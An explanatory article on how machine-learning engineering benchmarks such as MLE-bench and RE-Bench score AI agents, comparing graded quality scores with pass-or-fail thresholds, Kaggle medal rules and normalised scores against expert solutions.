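# Quality scores and pass-or-fail grading in machine-learning engineering benchmarks

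## What is a quality score, and how does it differ from pass or fail?

A benchmark for machine-learning engineering is a set of tasks in which an AI agent builds or improves a machine-learning system, and a grading program measures how good the result is. The agent is a language model that works through each task by itself, running code and using tools. Two well-known examples are MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from old data-science competitions, and RE-Bench, a smaller set of research problems from the evaluation group METR. The measurement depends on the task. It might be the share of images that a classifier labels correctly or the number of seconds that a program takes to run. Benchmark designers can use this measurement as a quality score, so that a better result earns a higher score, or they can grade pass or fail and record only whether the result meets a fixed threshold. Their choice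 affects, sometimes greatly, how good an agent looks and which agents look equal.

### What the agent receives and what it hands in

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) has a fairly typical setup, built from 75 finished competitions on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. For each competition, the agent gets a written description of the problem, the data, and up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. The data are split into a training set, which includes the right answers, or labels, and a test set, which does not. Kaggle often keeps its test labels private even after a competition ends, and in those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth. In a competition about telling dogs from cats, that leaves 22,500 labelled photographs for training and 2,500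 for testing.

The agent writes code, trains a model on the labelled examples, runs it on the unlabelled ones and submits a single file of predictions. The rules forbid the agent from filling in the file from its own knowledge, since a language model may have memorised some of the labels. A script, rather than a human judge, grades the work by comparing the predictions with the hidden labels and computing the measure that the competition's description specifies.

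The labels have to stay hidden because a model can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Tasks about speed have no labels to hide. The grader runs the program and times it, so the result depends a good deal on the machine. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which agents speed up existing software, gave each timing run its own processor cores and memory on one fixed type of cloud machine. Its scores varied by less than 0.5% between independent measurements.

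### From a raw metric to a quality score

The grading script outputs the *raw metric*, which is the quantity a task measures, in its own unit. Accuracy rises as the result gets better, while error and running time fall. Chan and colleagues report the raw metric for every competition but note that it is hard to combine across competitions, since each uses a different one. The raw metric can also mislead within a single task. Their code page, *MLE-Bench*, lists three competitions in which the best and median human scores are very close, so an agent could come close to the winning score and still do worse than half the human entries.

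A *quality score* is any graded score that rises with how good the result is. Most designers build one by comparing the raw metric with fixed points that give it meaning. The *baseline* is a weak or starting result, such as the unmodified program or a random guess, and the *reference* is a strong result, usually a human expert's. A common convention puts the baseline at 0 and the reference at 1, and agents that beat the reference score above 1 if the designers allow it. Designers use several formulas to fill in the rest of the scale.

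Before a submission is graded, it must pass a *validity check*, which tests that it is well formed and within the rules. On MLE-bench, an agent may check its file as often as it likes with a tool that reports errors but gives no score. Even so, agents often failed to produce a valid file in 2024. Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in AIDE, a scaffold written for Kaggle competitions. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. GPT-4o submitted a file in 70.7% of attempts and a valid file in only 54.9%. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, the figures were 98.4% and 82.8%, so about a sixth of its attempts failed before the quality of the predictions mattered.

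*Pass-or-fail grading* gives a run 1 if it meets a fixed condition and 0 if it does not. The condition can be reaching a *threshold*, a set value of the raw metric, but it need not involve a measured quantity.

### Software repair: tests accept or reject

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, is the most familiar case without a measured quantity. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's complete code and the text of an issue, typically a bug report or a feature request, and returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first set failed before the project's developers fixed the issue and passed afterwards, so they check the repair. Tests in the second set passed both before and after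 the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The median problem has 51 tests in the second set. A patch resolves the issue only if it applies cleanly and passes every test, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated test scores 0, the same as an empty patch.

The benchmark's score is the percentage of issues resolved. When Jimenez and colleagues first ran it, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, reached 1.96%. Most later results use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software engineers screened for flaws. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two leading entries on its public leaderboard, retrieved in July 2026, each resolved 396 of the 500. Both resolved the same 378 problems, and each resolved 18 that the other did not.

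Pass-or-fail grading suits bug fixes well enough, because a bug report mostly asks for behaviour that the program either has or lacks. If the tests don't measure a quantity, a binary grade discards no measurements. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined the tests for 30 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found none that compares a quantity with a threshold. A sample of that size could still miss such tests if up to 10 or 15% of problems had them.

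Pass-or-fail grading, however, depends entirely on the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. OpenAI has stopped reporting the SWE-bench Verified score, partly because of these flaws and partly because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

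### Three programs and one threshold

Speed is different, because there the grader has a number in hand. Suppose that a program takes 100 seconds to run and that an expert rewrites it to take 20. Agents A, B and C attempt the same job, and their versions take 19, 5 and 21 seconds. All three give correct output. The raw metric is the running time, the baseline is 100 seconds and the reference is 20. If the designers also put the threshold at the expert's time, the results are these:

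| Program | Running time | Speedup over the original | Speed relative to the expert | Grade against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 s | 1× | 0.20 | – |
| Expert | 20 s | 5× | 1.00 | – |
| Agent A | 19 s | 5.3× | 1.05 | pass |
| Agent B | 5 s | 20× | 4.00 | pass |
| Agent C | 21 s | 4.8× | 0.95 | fail |

A and B pass and C fails, so A gets the same grade as B even though its running time is much closer to C's. A is only two seconds faster than C, while B's program runs almost four times as fast as A's. A small variation in timing could also change C's grade. If a second timing came out 5% faster, C would pass, and its grade would jump from 0 to 1 while its speed relative to the expert rose only from 0.95 to 1.00.

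Whether a program passes depends on the threshold as much as on the program. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 102 real optimisation tasks of this kind from 10 codebases, each with an expert's solution. A patch succeeds if it applies cleanly, passes all correctness checks and reaches 95% of the expert's speed. C's program reaches 20/21 of that speed, or 95.2%, so under this rule C would pass and all three agents would tie. If passing required a tenfold speedup over the original, only B would pass.

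Shetty and colleagues showed how much the threshold can matter by varying it. Their best agent, running Anthropic's Claude 4.0, succeeded on 70% of tasks with no speed requirement, but on fewer than 5% when its code had to reach 95% of the expert's speed. Both pass rates are correct, but either one alone would mislead a reader, because the agent usually wrote working code and almost never matched the expert's speed.

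Ma and colleagues used much the same kind of task but scored the speedup itself instead of grading pass or fail. A valid patch's score is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, so if the expert achieves 5× and the agent 1.2×, the score is 1.2/5, or 0.24. A, B and C would get 1.05, 4.00 and 0.95 (fourth column of the table). Ma and colleagues argue, soundly, that percentages of solved tasks bunch up near 0% at first and near 100% later, which leaves little room to compare systems, whereas a ratio can keep rising after agents overtake the expert. Shetty and colleagues also recognise that speedups have no upper limit, and they report them as a secondary measure. They prefer the pass rate as the headline measure because the peculiarities of individual tasks can skew raw speedups, which is also a sound reason.

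Pass rates and quality scores also have to be read differently. Ma and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini solves 62.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while its score on their own benchmark stays below 0.04. That score is an average of how far the model got towards the expert's speedup, so 0.04 would not mean that the model solved 4% of the tasks.

### Most benchmarks use both kinds of grading

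A program that prints the wrong answer in one second is no use to anyone, so benchmarks of speed check correctness first. *KernelBench* (2025), in which language models write code for graphics processors, builds this check into its metric:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, the speedup compares the model's code with the standard version in the PyTorch library, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 when both parts hold and as 0 otherwise. At $p = 0$ the formula gives the rate of correct answers, and at $p = 1$ it counts only code that is correct and faster than PyTorch. Plotting the result for many values of $p$ shows the spread of speedups using a series of pass-or-fail grades, which avoids having to choose a single threshold.

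*HPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-performance computing code, reports both a pass-or-fail measure and a quality score. The pass-or-fail measure, Fast@k, is the chance that at least one of k candidate programs is both correct and fast enough. The quality score, Speedup@k, is the expected speedup of the best correct candidate among k.

Designers also have to decide how to score invalid results, so two benchmarks that measure the same speeds can still penalize broken code differently. *HPC-Bench* gives incorrect code a speedup of zero. Ma and colleagues score a patch that fails the tests as if the agent had left the program unchanged. If an expert achieved a 5× speedup, the failed patch would score 1/5, or 0.2, instead of the zero it would get under a strict rule.

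Other graders take a measurement and then convert it to pass or fail using a threshold. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. In one, the agent must speed up a slow database query, and the test times the query and passes it if the time is below a limit. Dong and colleagues point out that the running time then goes unused. They found that 18 of the 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold in this way. MLE-bench does something similar on a larger scale, since its headline figure is the share of attempts that would have won a Kaggle medal. A pass rate may thus be based on a good measurement, but whether anyone can recover that measurement depends on what the benchmark's operators keep and publish.

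### An early compromise: MLAgentBench

The practice of measuring a quantity and then counting successes goes back to MLAgentBench, one of the first benchmarks in the field. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, with 15 tasks in its first version. The agent received a task description, data and, for most tasks, starter code with a simple working model. According to the benchmark's code page, *MLAgentBench*, the evaluation script was kept in a separate folder that the agent could not access. A run succeeded if its final result improved on the starter code's average performance by more than 10%.

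One task used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. In a run that Huang and colleagues describe, the starter model labelled 52.53% of the test images correctly, and the agent's altered model reached 64.31%. That is a success whether the required 10% improvement is relative to the baseline (a bar of about 57.8%) or in percentage points (about 62.5%). A model with 90% accuracy would have received the same pass-or-fail grade.

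A 10% improvement was also much harder to achieve on some tasks than on others. For a few tasks, the starter code did not run by itself, so the designers compared the agent with a trivial guess instead. When the agent had to sort film reviews into positive and negative, the guess was right half the time, so a 10% improvement over it was not much of an achievement.

Huang and colleagues reported the average improvement over the baseline alongside the success rate, to show the size of the gains. On a task of sorting research papers by subject, their agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded in almost 90% of runs, with an average improvement of 48.18%. The success rate includes every run, but the average improvement includes only those that ended with a valid submission. An agent that often crashed but otherwise did very well would therefore have a low success rate and a high average improvement.

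The published version of *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) reduced the set to 13 tasks. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%. Across agents and tasks, success rates ranged from 100% on well-established datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle challenges. MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues designed later that year, gave the agent no starter solution to improve. It based the bar for success on the results of the people who had entered each competition, rather than on a fixed percentage above a weak program's score.

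## How does MLE-bench turn Kaggle results into a score?

Kaggle's leaderboard for each competition lists the teams that entered and their scores. Chan and colleagues use these leaderboards to rank an AI agent against the human entrants. MLE-bench's grading code computes the agent's raw metric, finds the rank it would have earned, and checks whether that rank was high enough for a medal. The benchmark's main score is the *medal rate*, the share of attempts that would have won a bronze, silver or gold medal.

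### Choosing and rebuilding the competitions

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished competitions. They removed Kaggle's Community Competitions, whose quality Kaggle checks less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. Each competition had to require skills that machine-learning engineers still use and have a description clear enough to work from. The team also had to be able to compute its scoring metric on their own machines and, where the test labels were private, make a fair substitute for the test set. They kept 75 competitions, plus seven more for developers to tune their agents on.

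MLE-bench groups its 75 competitions by the estimated time an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models. It rates 22 competitions as low complexity (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours). The 22 low-complexity competitions make up MLE-bench Lite, which many researchers use because one pass through the full set, at 24 hours per competition, takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor.

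Chan and colleagues then wrote grading code for each competition and saved a copy of its leaderboard between May and August 2024. A Kaggle competition can have two leaderboards. Entrants see the public one while the competition is open. The private one uses different test data and determines the final ranking. Chan and colleagues use the private leaderboard because some entries had overfitted to the public one, doing well on its test data but worse on other data.

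### The medal rule

Kaggle's rule for awarding medals depends on the number of teams in a competition. Chan and colleagues apply it to all 75 competitions, including some in which Kaggle awarded no medals.

| Size of the field | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 teams | best 40% | best 20% | best 10% |
| 100 to 249 teams | best 40% | best 20% | first 10 places |
| 250 to 999 teams | first 100 places | first 50 places | first 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |
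| 1,000 teams or more | best 10% | best 5% | first 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, the bronze cut-off is the top 10%, or 150th place, and the silver cut-off is 75th place. Gold covers ten places plus one for every 500 teams, so it ends at 13th. The number of gold places grows slowly with the field. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) gives the examples of 11 gold places for 500 teams and 20 for 5,000.

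Because the leaderboard is a saved copy, each cut-off rank corresponds to a fixed value of the raw metric. *MLZero* (2025) lists these values for many of the Lite competitions. In the dogs-versus-cats competition, where the metric is an error and lower is better, the median entry scored 0.1222, and the thresholds are 0.0613 for bronze, 0.0504 for silver and 0.0388 for gold. An agent with an error of 0.0620 gets no medal, so its attempt adds no more to the medal rate than one that crashed. An agent with an error of 0.0610 gets bronze, which adds as much to the medal rate as the gold it would get for an error of 0.0100.

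The medal rate is pass-or-fail grading of a measured quantity. It differs from the speed benchmarks in where its threshold comes from. GSO's threshold depends on one expert's program, whereas the threshold for a medal depends on how many people entered a competition and how good they were.

Chan and colleagues wanted a single figure that would be hard to max out. They point out that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, so an agent with a medal rate of 100% would match what the best human competitors achieved over years of work. Raw metrics can only track progress on a single competition, because their units differ. For example, the error in a competition on New York taxi fares is in dollars, with a bronze threshold of about 2.92, and can't sensibly be averaged with the share of images a classifier gets right. Medals avoid this problem because they are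 based on rank, so at least on paper they mean the same thing in every competition.

The drawback of counting medals is that agents of different quality can tie. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six versions of the AIDE scaffold on 17 of the Lite competitions, with three attempts at each. Four of the versions each won 11 medals in 51 attempts, but their mean percentiles ranged from 36.9 to 47.2. The mean percentile is the average share of human entries that a submission beats. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) also reports the medal rate but uses a percentile for its main analysis, partly because small differences near a medal threshold add noise to the medal totals.

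### What the first agents scored

Chan and colleagues announced their first results in October 2024. Later agents have scored far higher, but the breakdown still helps show what goes into a medal rate. Besides AIDE, Chan and colleagues used OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, and MLAB, the scaffold from MLAgentBench.

| Model and scaffold | Valid submission | Above the median entry | Any medal |
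|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

All the percentages are shares of all attempts, so an invalid file counts against an agent in every column. With AIDE, o1-preview won almost twice as many medals as GPT-4o, but among valid submissions alone, their medal rates were about 20% and 16%. Much of o1-preview's lead therefore came from submitting valid files more often. This comparison is rough, because GPT-4o may have produced valid files mainly in the easier competitions.

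A medal rate is a score for a model and a scaffold together, and the scaffold mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-4o produced valid files at fairly similar rates in all three scaffolds, but it won about ten times as many medals in AIDE as in MLAB. Chan and colleagues noticed that agents in MLAB and OpenHands often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out or it reached a cap on the number of solutions.

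More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold, whereas most medals in a large human field are bronze or silver. The agent won gold in 9.4% of its attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%, so when it won a medal, it tended to beat the bronze threshold by a good margin. It averaged seven golds per pass through the benchmark, more than the five that Kaggle requires for its Grandmaster title, but Chan and colleagues caution that the comparison is loose. Some of the competitions never awarded medals, the data and grading differ slightly from Kaggle's, and the agent often had newer technology than the people it was ranked against.

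### More attempts and more time

The results above are averages over single attempts. Chan and colleagues also estimated *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a competition wins a medal:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{competitions}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts an agent made at a competition and $c$ is the number that won a medal. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, all failed to win a medal. Suppose the agent won a medal in 2 of 16 attempts. One attempt drawn at random has a 12.5% chance of being a medal winner, and the chance that a draw of eight includes at least one is $1 - 3003/12870$, or about 77%. If the agent never won a medal, the result is zero for every $k$. The $\mathbb{E}$ in front means the average over all competitions.

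For o1-preview, pass@k rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If the agent had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would win at least one medal about 77% of the time ($1 - 0.831^8$). The actual figure is less than half of that, which means that the agent won repeatedly in some competitions and almost never in most of the others, where extra attempts help little.

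pass@k counts a medal in any of k attempts, so it leaves out the difficulty of choosing which attempt to submit. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Chan and colleagues defend it on the ground that anyone with an automatic measure can run many attempts and keep the best. This is true only if people can tell which attempt is best without seeing the hidden labels. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite experiments on MLE-bench in which choosing an agent's final submission by its test score, instead of its score on the agent's own validation data, raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

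Extra time helped less than extra attempts. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and graded its best solution every hour, the medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Many of the medals came in the first couple of hours, and the total occasionally fell because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning solution with one it wrongly rated higher. Six separate 24-hour attempts by the same agent (144 hours in total) gave a pass@6 of 17.0%, though pass@6 assumes that the best attempt is always selected.

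Adding graphics processors made hardly any difference to GPT-4o's medal rate, which was 9.1% with none, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. These figures are within each other's margins of error. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read from the two-processor setup, the agent never tried to use the second processor.

### Is a medal equally hard to win everywhere?

The medal rule changes with the number of teams so that a given medal, according to Chan and colleagues, "should always reflect a similar level of achievement". Medals from different competitions can be added up fairly if they are equally hard to win. In a field of 80 teams, an entry can win bronze by beating about 60% of the others, while in a field of 1,500 it has to beat 90%. The two bronzes are equally hard to win only if large fields contain a much higher share of weak entries.

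The six versions of AIDE that Ko and colleagues tested made 306 submissions across 17 competitions and won 31 golds. Seventeen of those golds came from the 18 submissions to one competition, on detecting insults in online comments, which had only 50 teams, so fifth place was enough for gold. Twelve competitions produced no golds. A competition on identifying birds had 81 teams and one on Russian text had 163, so a place in the top 40% would have won bronze in either, but none of the 36 submissions to them placed that high. The number of teams is evidently a poor guide to how hard a medal is to win, and the strength of the entrants must matter too.

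**Crowded leaderboards.** The median and top human scores nearly coincide in three competitions, including one about toxic comments run by the Google unit Jigsaw. *MLZero* lists that competition's median as 0.9808, its bronze threshold as 0.9864 and its gold threshold as 0.9874, on a measure where 1 is perfect. With 4,539 teams, bronze ends at 453rd place and gold at 19th, so the scores for more than 400 places differ by at most 0.001.

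The other two are practice competitions with tabular data, from December 2021 and May 2022. For the first, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) lists, to three decimal places, a median accuracy of 0.953 and a threshold of 0.956 for all three medals. MLE-bench's test set for this competition has about 400,000 rows, so random sampling should change an accuracy by only about 0.0003, and the gap between the median and a medal is probably not just noise. But the gap is very small, and it is hard to think of a practical use in which it would matter.

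The same thing can happen at the top of the scale. In a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, which is not among the three, Ko and colleagues found that 150 of the 1,221 teams had a perfect score, so every medal requires a perfect score and a submission with 0.99996 gets no medal. Percentiles don't solve this problem, because any score based on rank magnifies small differences where many entrants are close together. In a competition on English text, for example, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th.

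MLE-bench usually grades an agent's submission on different data from the data Kaggle used to grade the human entries. Chan and colleagues checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets, and expected scores to be comparable with the leaderboard, especially on average. But some of the new test sets are tiny. A competition on kidney images has three test images, and one on finding ink in ancient scrolls has a single scroll fragment. Each image contains many pixels to classify, but an agent whose method happens to suit that one fragment has an advantage the human entrants did not have.

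Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) tested the comparison directly in *KompeteAI*. They ran six combinations of agent and model once each on Lite competitions that still accept late entries on Kaggle, then graded the results on both MLE-bench's test sets and the real leaderboards. All six won more medals on MLE-bench. AIDE with o1-preview, for example, won medals in three of 15 competitions on MLE-bench (20%) and one on Kaggle (7%), with no overlap between them. With such small counts, each result is weak evidence by itself, but all six differ in the same direction, which suggests that the rebuilt test sets make medals easier to win. This affects comparisons between agents less than comparisons with people, since every agent gets the same rebuilt test set.

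An agent that enters a 2013 competition can use models and software that nobody had in 2013. But human entrants often had weeks or months to work, and could submit up to five times a day and see a public leaderboard score each time. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours and doesn't show it any scores. Chan and colleagues say in their slides that comparisons with the human results are "not apples-to-apples".

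Chan and colleagues found that their agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. Newer tools may explain many of the medals, but the recent competitions are also often harder, which could also produce this pattern. Kulibaba and colleagues assembled 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, in which people and agents had nearly the same tools. None of the agents they tested won a medal. Their own agent beat 14% of the human entrants in these competitions, compared with 47.6% in older ones from MLE-bench.

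A live test gave very different results. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoMind*, entered an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini in eight competitions that were still running, and submitted its files directly to Kaggle. The last column below shows the medal rule applied to the ranks they report.

| Competition | Rank | Teams | Medal under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | gold |
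| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | silver |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | bronze |

The agent would have won a medal in all eight competitions, compared with only 36% of the 75 in MLE-bench. Other teams could still overtake it, and eight competitions is a small sample. But the agent had no help from a rebuilt test set or from hindsight. Like human competitors, it could read code that other entrants had shared.

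The two groups' results probably differ in large part because they chose different competitions. Kulibaba and colleagues picked recent ones with large prizes and strong participation, and gave their agents six hours. Li and colleagues allowed 24 hours in their benchmark runs and included competitions with only 51 and 67 teams. The same medal rule can therefore give a medal rate of 0% or 100% on recent competitions, depending on the agent, its time limit and its human competitors.

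## How does RE-Bench score open-ended research tasks, and what changes when the same runs are graded pass or fail?

RE-Bench, which METR built, has only seven tasks and scores agents against a human expert's strong solution to each, rather than against a leaderboard of human competitors. Each task comes with starting code, and an agent's score shows how far it got from that code towards the expert's solution, or how far past it. METR's researchers have also graded runs on these tasks pass or fail to estimate how long a task AI agents can complete. An agent can look fairly good by its score but very poor when its runs are graded pass or fail.

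### The seven tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks and the quantity the grader computes for each. METR intended every task to take a human expert about eight hours.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What the grader computes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does | Logarithm of the time to fine-tune on 1,000 examples |
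| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast graphics-processor program for a prefix sum (a running total) | Logarithm of the time for 100 billion random inputs |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose word representations are in the wrong order | log(loss − 1.5) on web text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best model width and number of training steps for a large training run, using only small ones | Loss with the chosen settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
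| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) on web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a good chatbot | Average share of wins against two other versions of GPT-2 |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve programming puzzles in the Rust language | Share solved of 175 held-out problems |

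The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The agent tries to lower the raw metric in five of the tasks and raise it in the chatbot and Rust tasks. Only the chatbot task uses another language model, Llama-3 8B, to pick the winning answers, so its raw metric depends partly on which answers that model tends to pick. In the scaling-law task, each experiment is limited to less than a fiftieth of the computation of the training run the agent is planning, so the agent has to extrapolate.

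### One scale from the starting code to the expert

METR puts seconds, losses and win rates on one scale by converting each of them to a *normalised score*, which is 0 for the starting code and 1 for the expert's reference. A straight line through those two points gives the rest of the scale:

$$s = \frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{ref}} - x_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $x$ is the quantity that the grader computes for the agent's result, and the other two values are for the starting code and the reference. The formula works whether a low or a high $x$ is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction change sign together. RE-Bench does not cap the score at 1, and its overall score is the plain average over the tasks.

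In the two speed tasks, $x$ is the logarithm of the running time, so cutting the time by a given ratio always adds the same amount to the score. In the earlier example, a program took 100 seconds and an expert cut that to 20, so each halving of the time adds log 2 / log 5, or 0.43. The agents whose versions took 19, 5 and 21 seconds would score 1.03, 1.86 and 0.97. SWE-fficiency's method, which divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, gave the five-second version 4.00. Because the logarithm raises the score less for a very large speedup, one such result pulls up an average less.

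The formula log(loss − 1.5) makes an improvement count for more as the loss gets closer to 1.5. Suppose the starting model had a loss of 5.5 and the expert's had 2.5, which are 4 and 1 above 1.5. An agent that reached 3.5, or 2 above 1.5, would score 0.5, even though it had closed two-thirds of the gap in loss. An agent that went past the expert to 2.0 would score 1.5, and the last half-point drop in loss would add as much to its score as the first two points did.

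The two tasks measured as a percentage are scored without a logarithm, but their scores have an upper limit. For example, if the starting code solved no problems and the expert's solution solved half of them, a perfect agent would score 2.

### What people score, and how agents use their time

A score of 1 matches the reference solution, which is better than what a typical expert achieves in eight hours. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), which covers tests of a Chinese language model, reports that the expert who wrote a reference solution had much longer than that. METR also collected 71 eight-hour runs by 61 people with professional machine-learning experience, and these averaged 0.64. An agent that averages 0.7 has therefore done slightly better than the average expert does in eight hours, but it is still well short of the reference.

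Scores vary a lot between people and over time. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives a median of 0.05 and a 90th percentile of 0.20 after two hours, when most people had barely improved on the starting code. After eight hours the median was 0.66 and the 90th percentile was 1.22, so the best experts beat the reference in far less time than its writer had. METR had asked participants to reach a good score within two hours and the best possible score within eight, and it warns that having both goals may have lowered both results.

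Agents often divide the same number of hours into separate attempts. In METR's tests, DeepSeek-V3 got eight hours on a task as 16 half-hour runs, and only the best run counted. This is called a *best-of-k* score, where k is the number of attempts. The best RE-Bench average at the end of 2024 was 0.61, which Binksmith and colleagues attribute to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 128 half-hour attempts at each task. Those 64 hours per task cost an estimated $1,300, compared with about $1,500 for a median eight-hour human run. The agent therefore came close to the median expert for similar money, but it was far worse than that expert in a single attempt.

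Best-of-k scoring is more defensible on RE-Bench than on MLE-bench, which shows agents no scores, because RE-Bench agents can run a command to check their current score as they work. The exception is the scaling-law task, where an agent can do well by picking lucky numbers, so keeping the best of 16 tries rewards the luckiest guess. METR left the task out of its DeepSeek-V3 average for that reason.

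### How high can the average go?

The *ceiling* of a task is the best result that anyone could plausibly reach. The research group Epoch AI estimates the ceilings of RE-Bench's seven tasks at 1.25, 1.36, 1.48, 1.80, 1.81, 2.51 and 2.53, with a mean of 1.82. An agent that only matches the expert on every task averages 1.00, or about 55% of the mean ceiling.

These ceilings also give the tasks unequal weight. An agent that got the maximum score on the two tasks with the highest ceilings and made no progress on the other five would average 0.72, more than the average human expert. If it also reached the 1.81 ceiling on a third task, it would average 0.98 despite scoring zero on the other four, almost the same as an agent that matched the expert reference solution on every task. On the task with a maximum of 1.25, by contrast, a perfect result scores only 0.25 more than the reference solution.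 An average above 1 therefore doesn't show that an agent generally beats the reference solutions, and readers need the individual task scores to check whether it does.

Epoch AI treats 1.82 as a theoretical maximum, which is too strong a label, and observes that some people who forecast RE-Bench scores for 2025 went above it. The estimates come from a survey by Binksmith and colleagues and represent what people could achieve within a week. Binksmith and colleagues put the mean at roughly 1.5 to 1.8 for a week's work. With no time limit they put it at around 2.0, which they call more uncertain, so a forecast of 1.9 would have been bold but not impossible.

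The ceiling also changes when an evaluator leaves out tasks. Several published averages cover only five of the seven tasks, including the 1.13 that Epoch AI reports for the end of 2025. The mean of the estimated maxima could range from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which five tasks are included. Five-task and seven-task averages are therefore not directly comparable, even if both are called RE-Bench scores.

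### Cutting the scores at a human average

To grade these runs pass or fail, METR first used the same threshold for every task. In its DeepSeek-V3 tests, which combined the RE-Bench tasks with 76 others, it counted any run that scored at least 0.8 as a success. METR thought this threshold suited most of the tasks but was too high for some and too low for others, and it planned to set one for each task. The 0.8 threshold was demanding on RE-Bench, where the average expert run scored 0.64.

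Kwa and colleagues then set separate thresholds. Their study covers 170 tasks: the seven from RE-Bench, 97 mostly longer software tasks from a collection called HCAST, and 66 that take a person under a minute. In HCAST, people worked towards a target score while the researchers timed them, so the target could also serve as the threshold for agents. This was impossible on RE-Bench, where everyone had eight hours to get the highest score they could. Kwa and colleagues therefore counted every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and set each task's threshold at the average score of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours.

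An agent now passes if it does at least as well as the average expert did in about eight hours. This condition is more meaningful than a flat 0.8 and usually easier than matching the reference. But anything unusual about the human runs affects the threshold. Kwa and colleagues point out that the experts could use AI tools on RE-Bench, which may have raised their scores and made the threshold harder to reach. Setting the threshold at the experts' average also means that, with a median close to the mean, roughly half of their own runs would fail.

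The pass rates below are from the same study. Each model made about eight attempts at each task.

| Model | Pass rate on RE-Bench | Pass rate on HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (later version) | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
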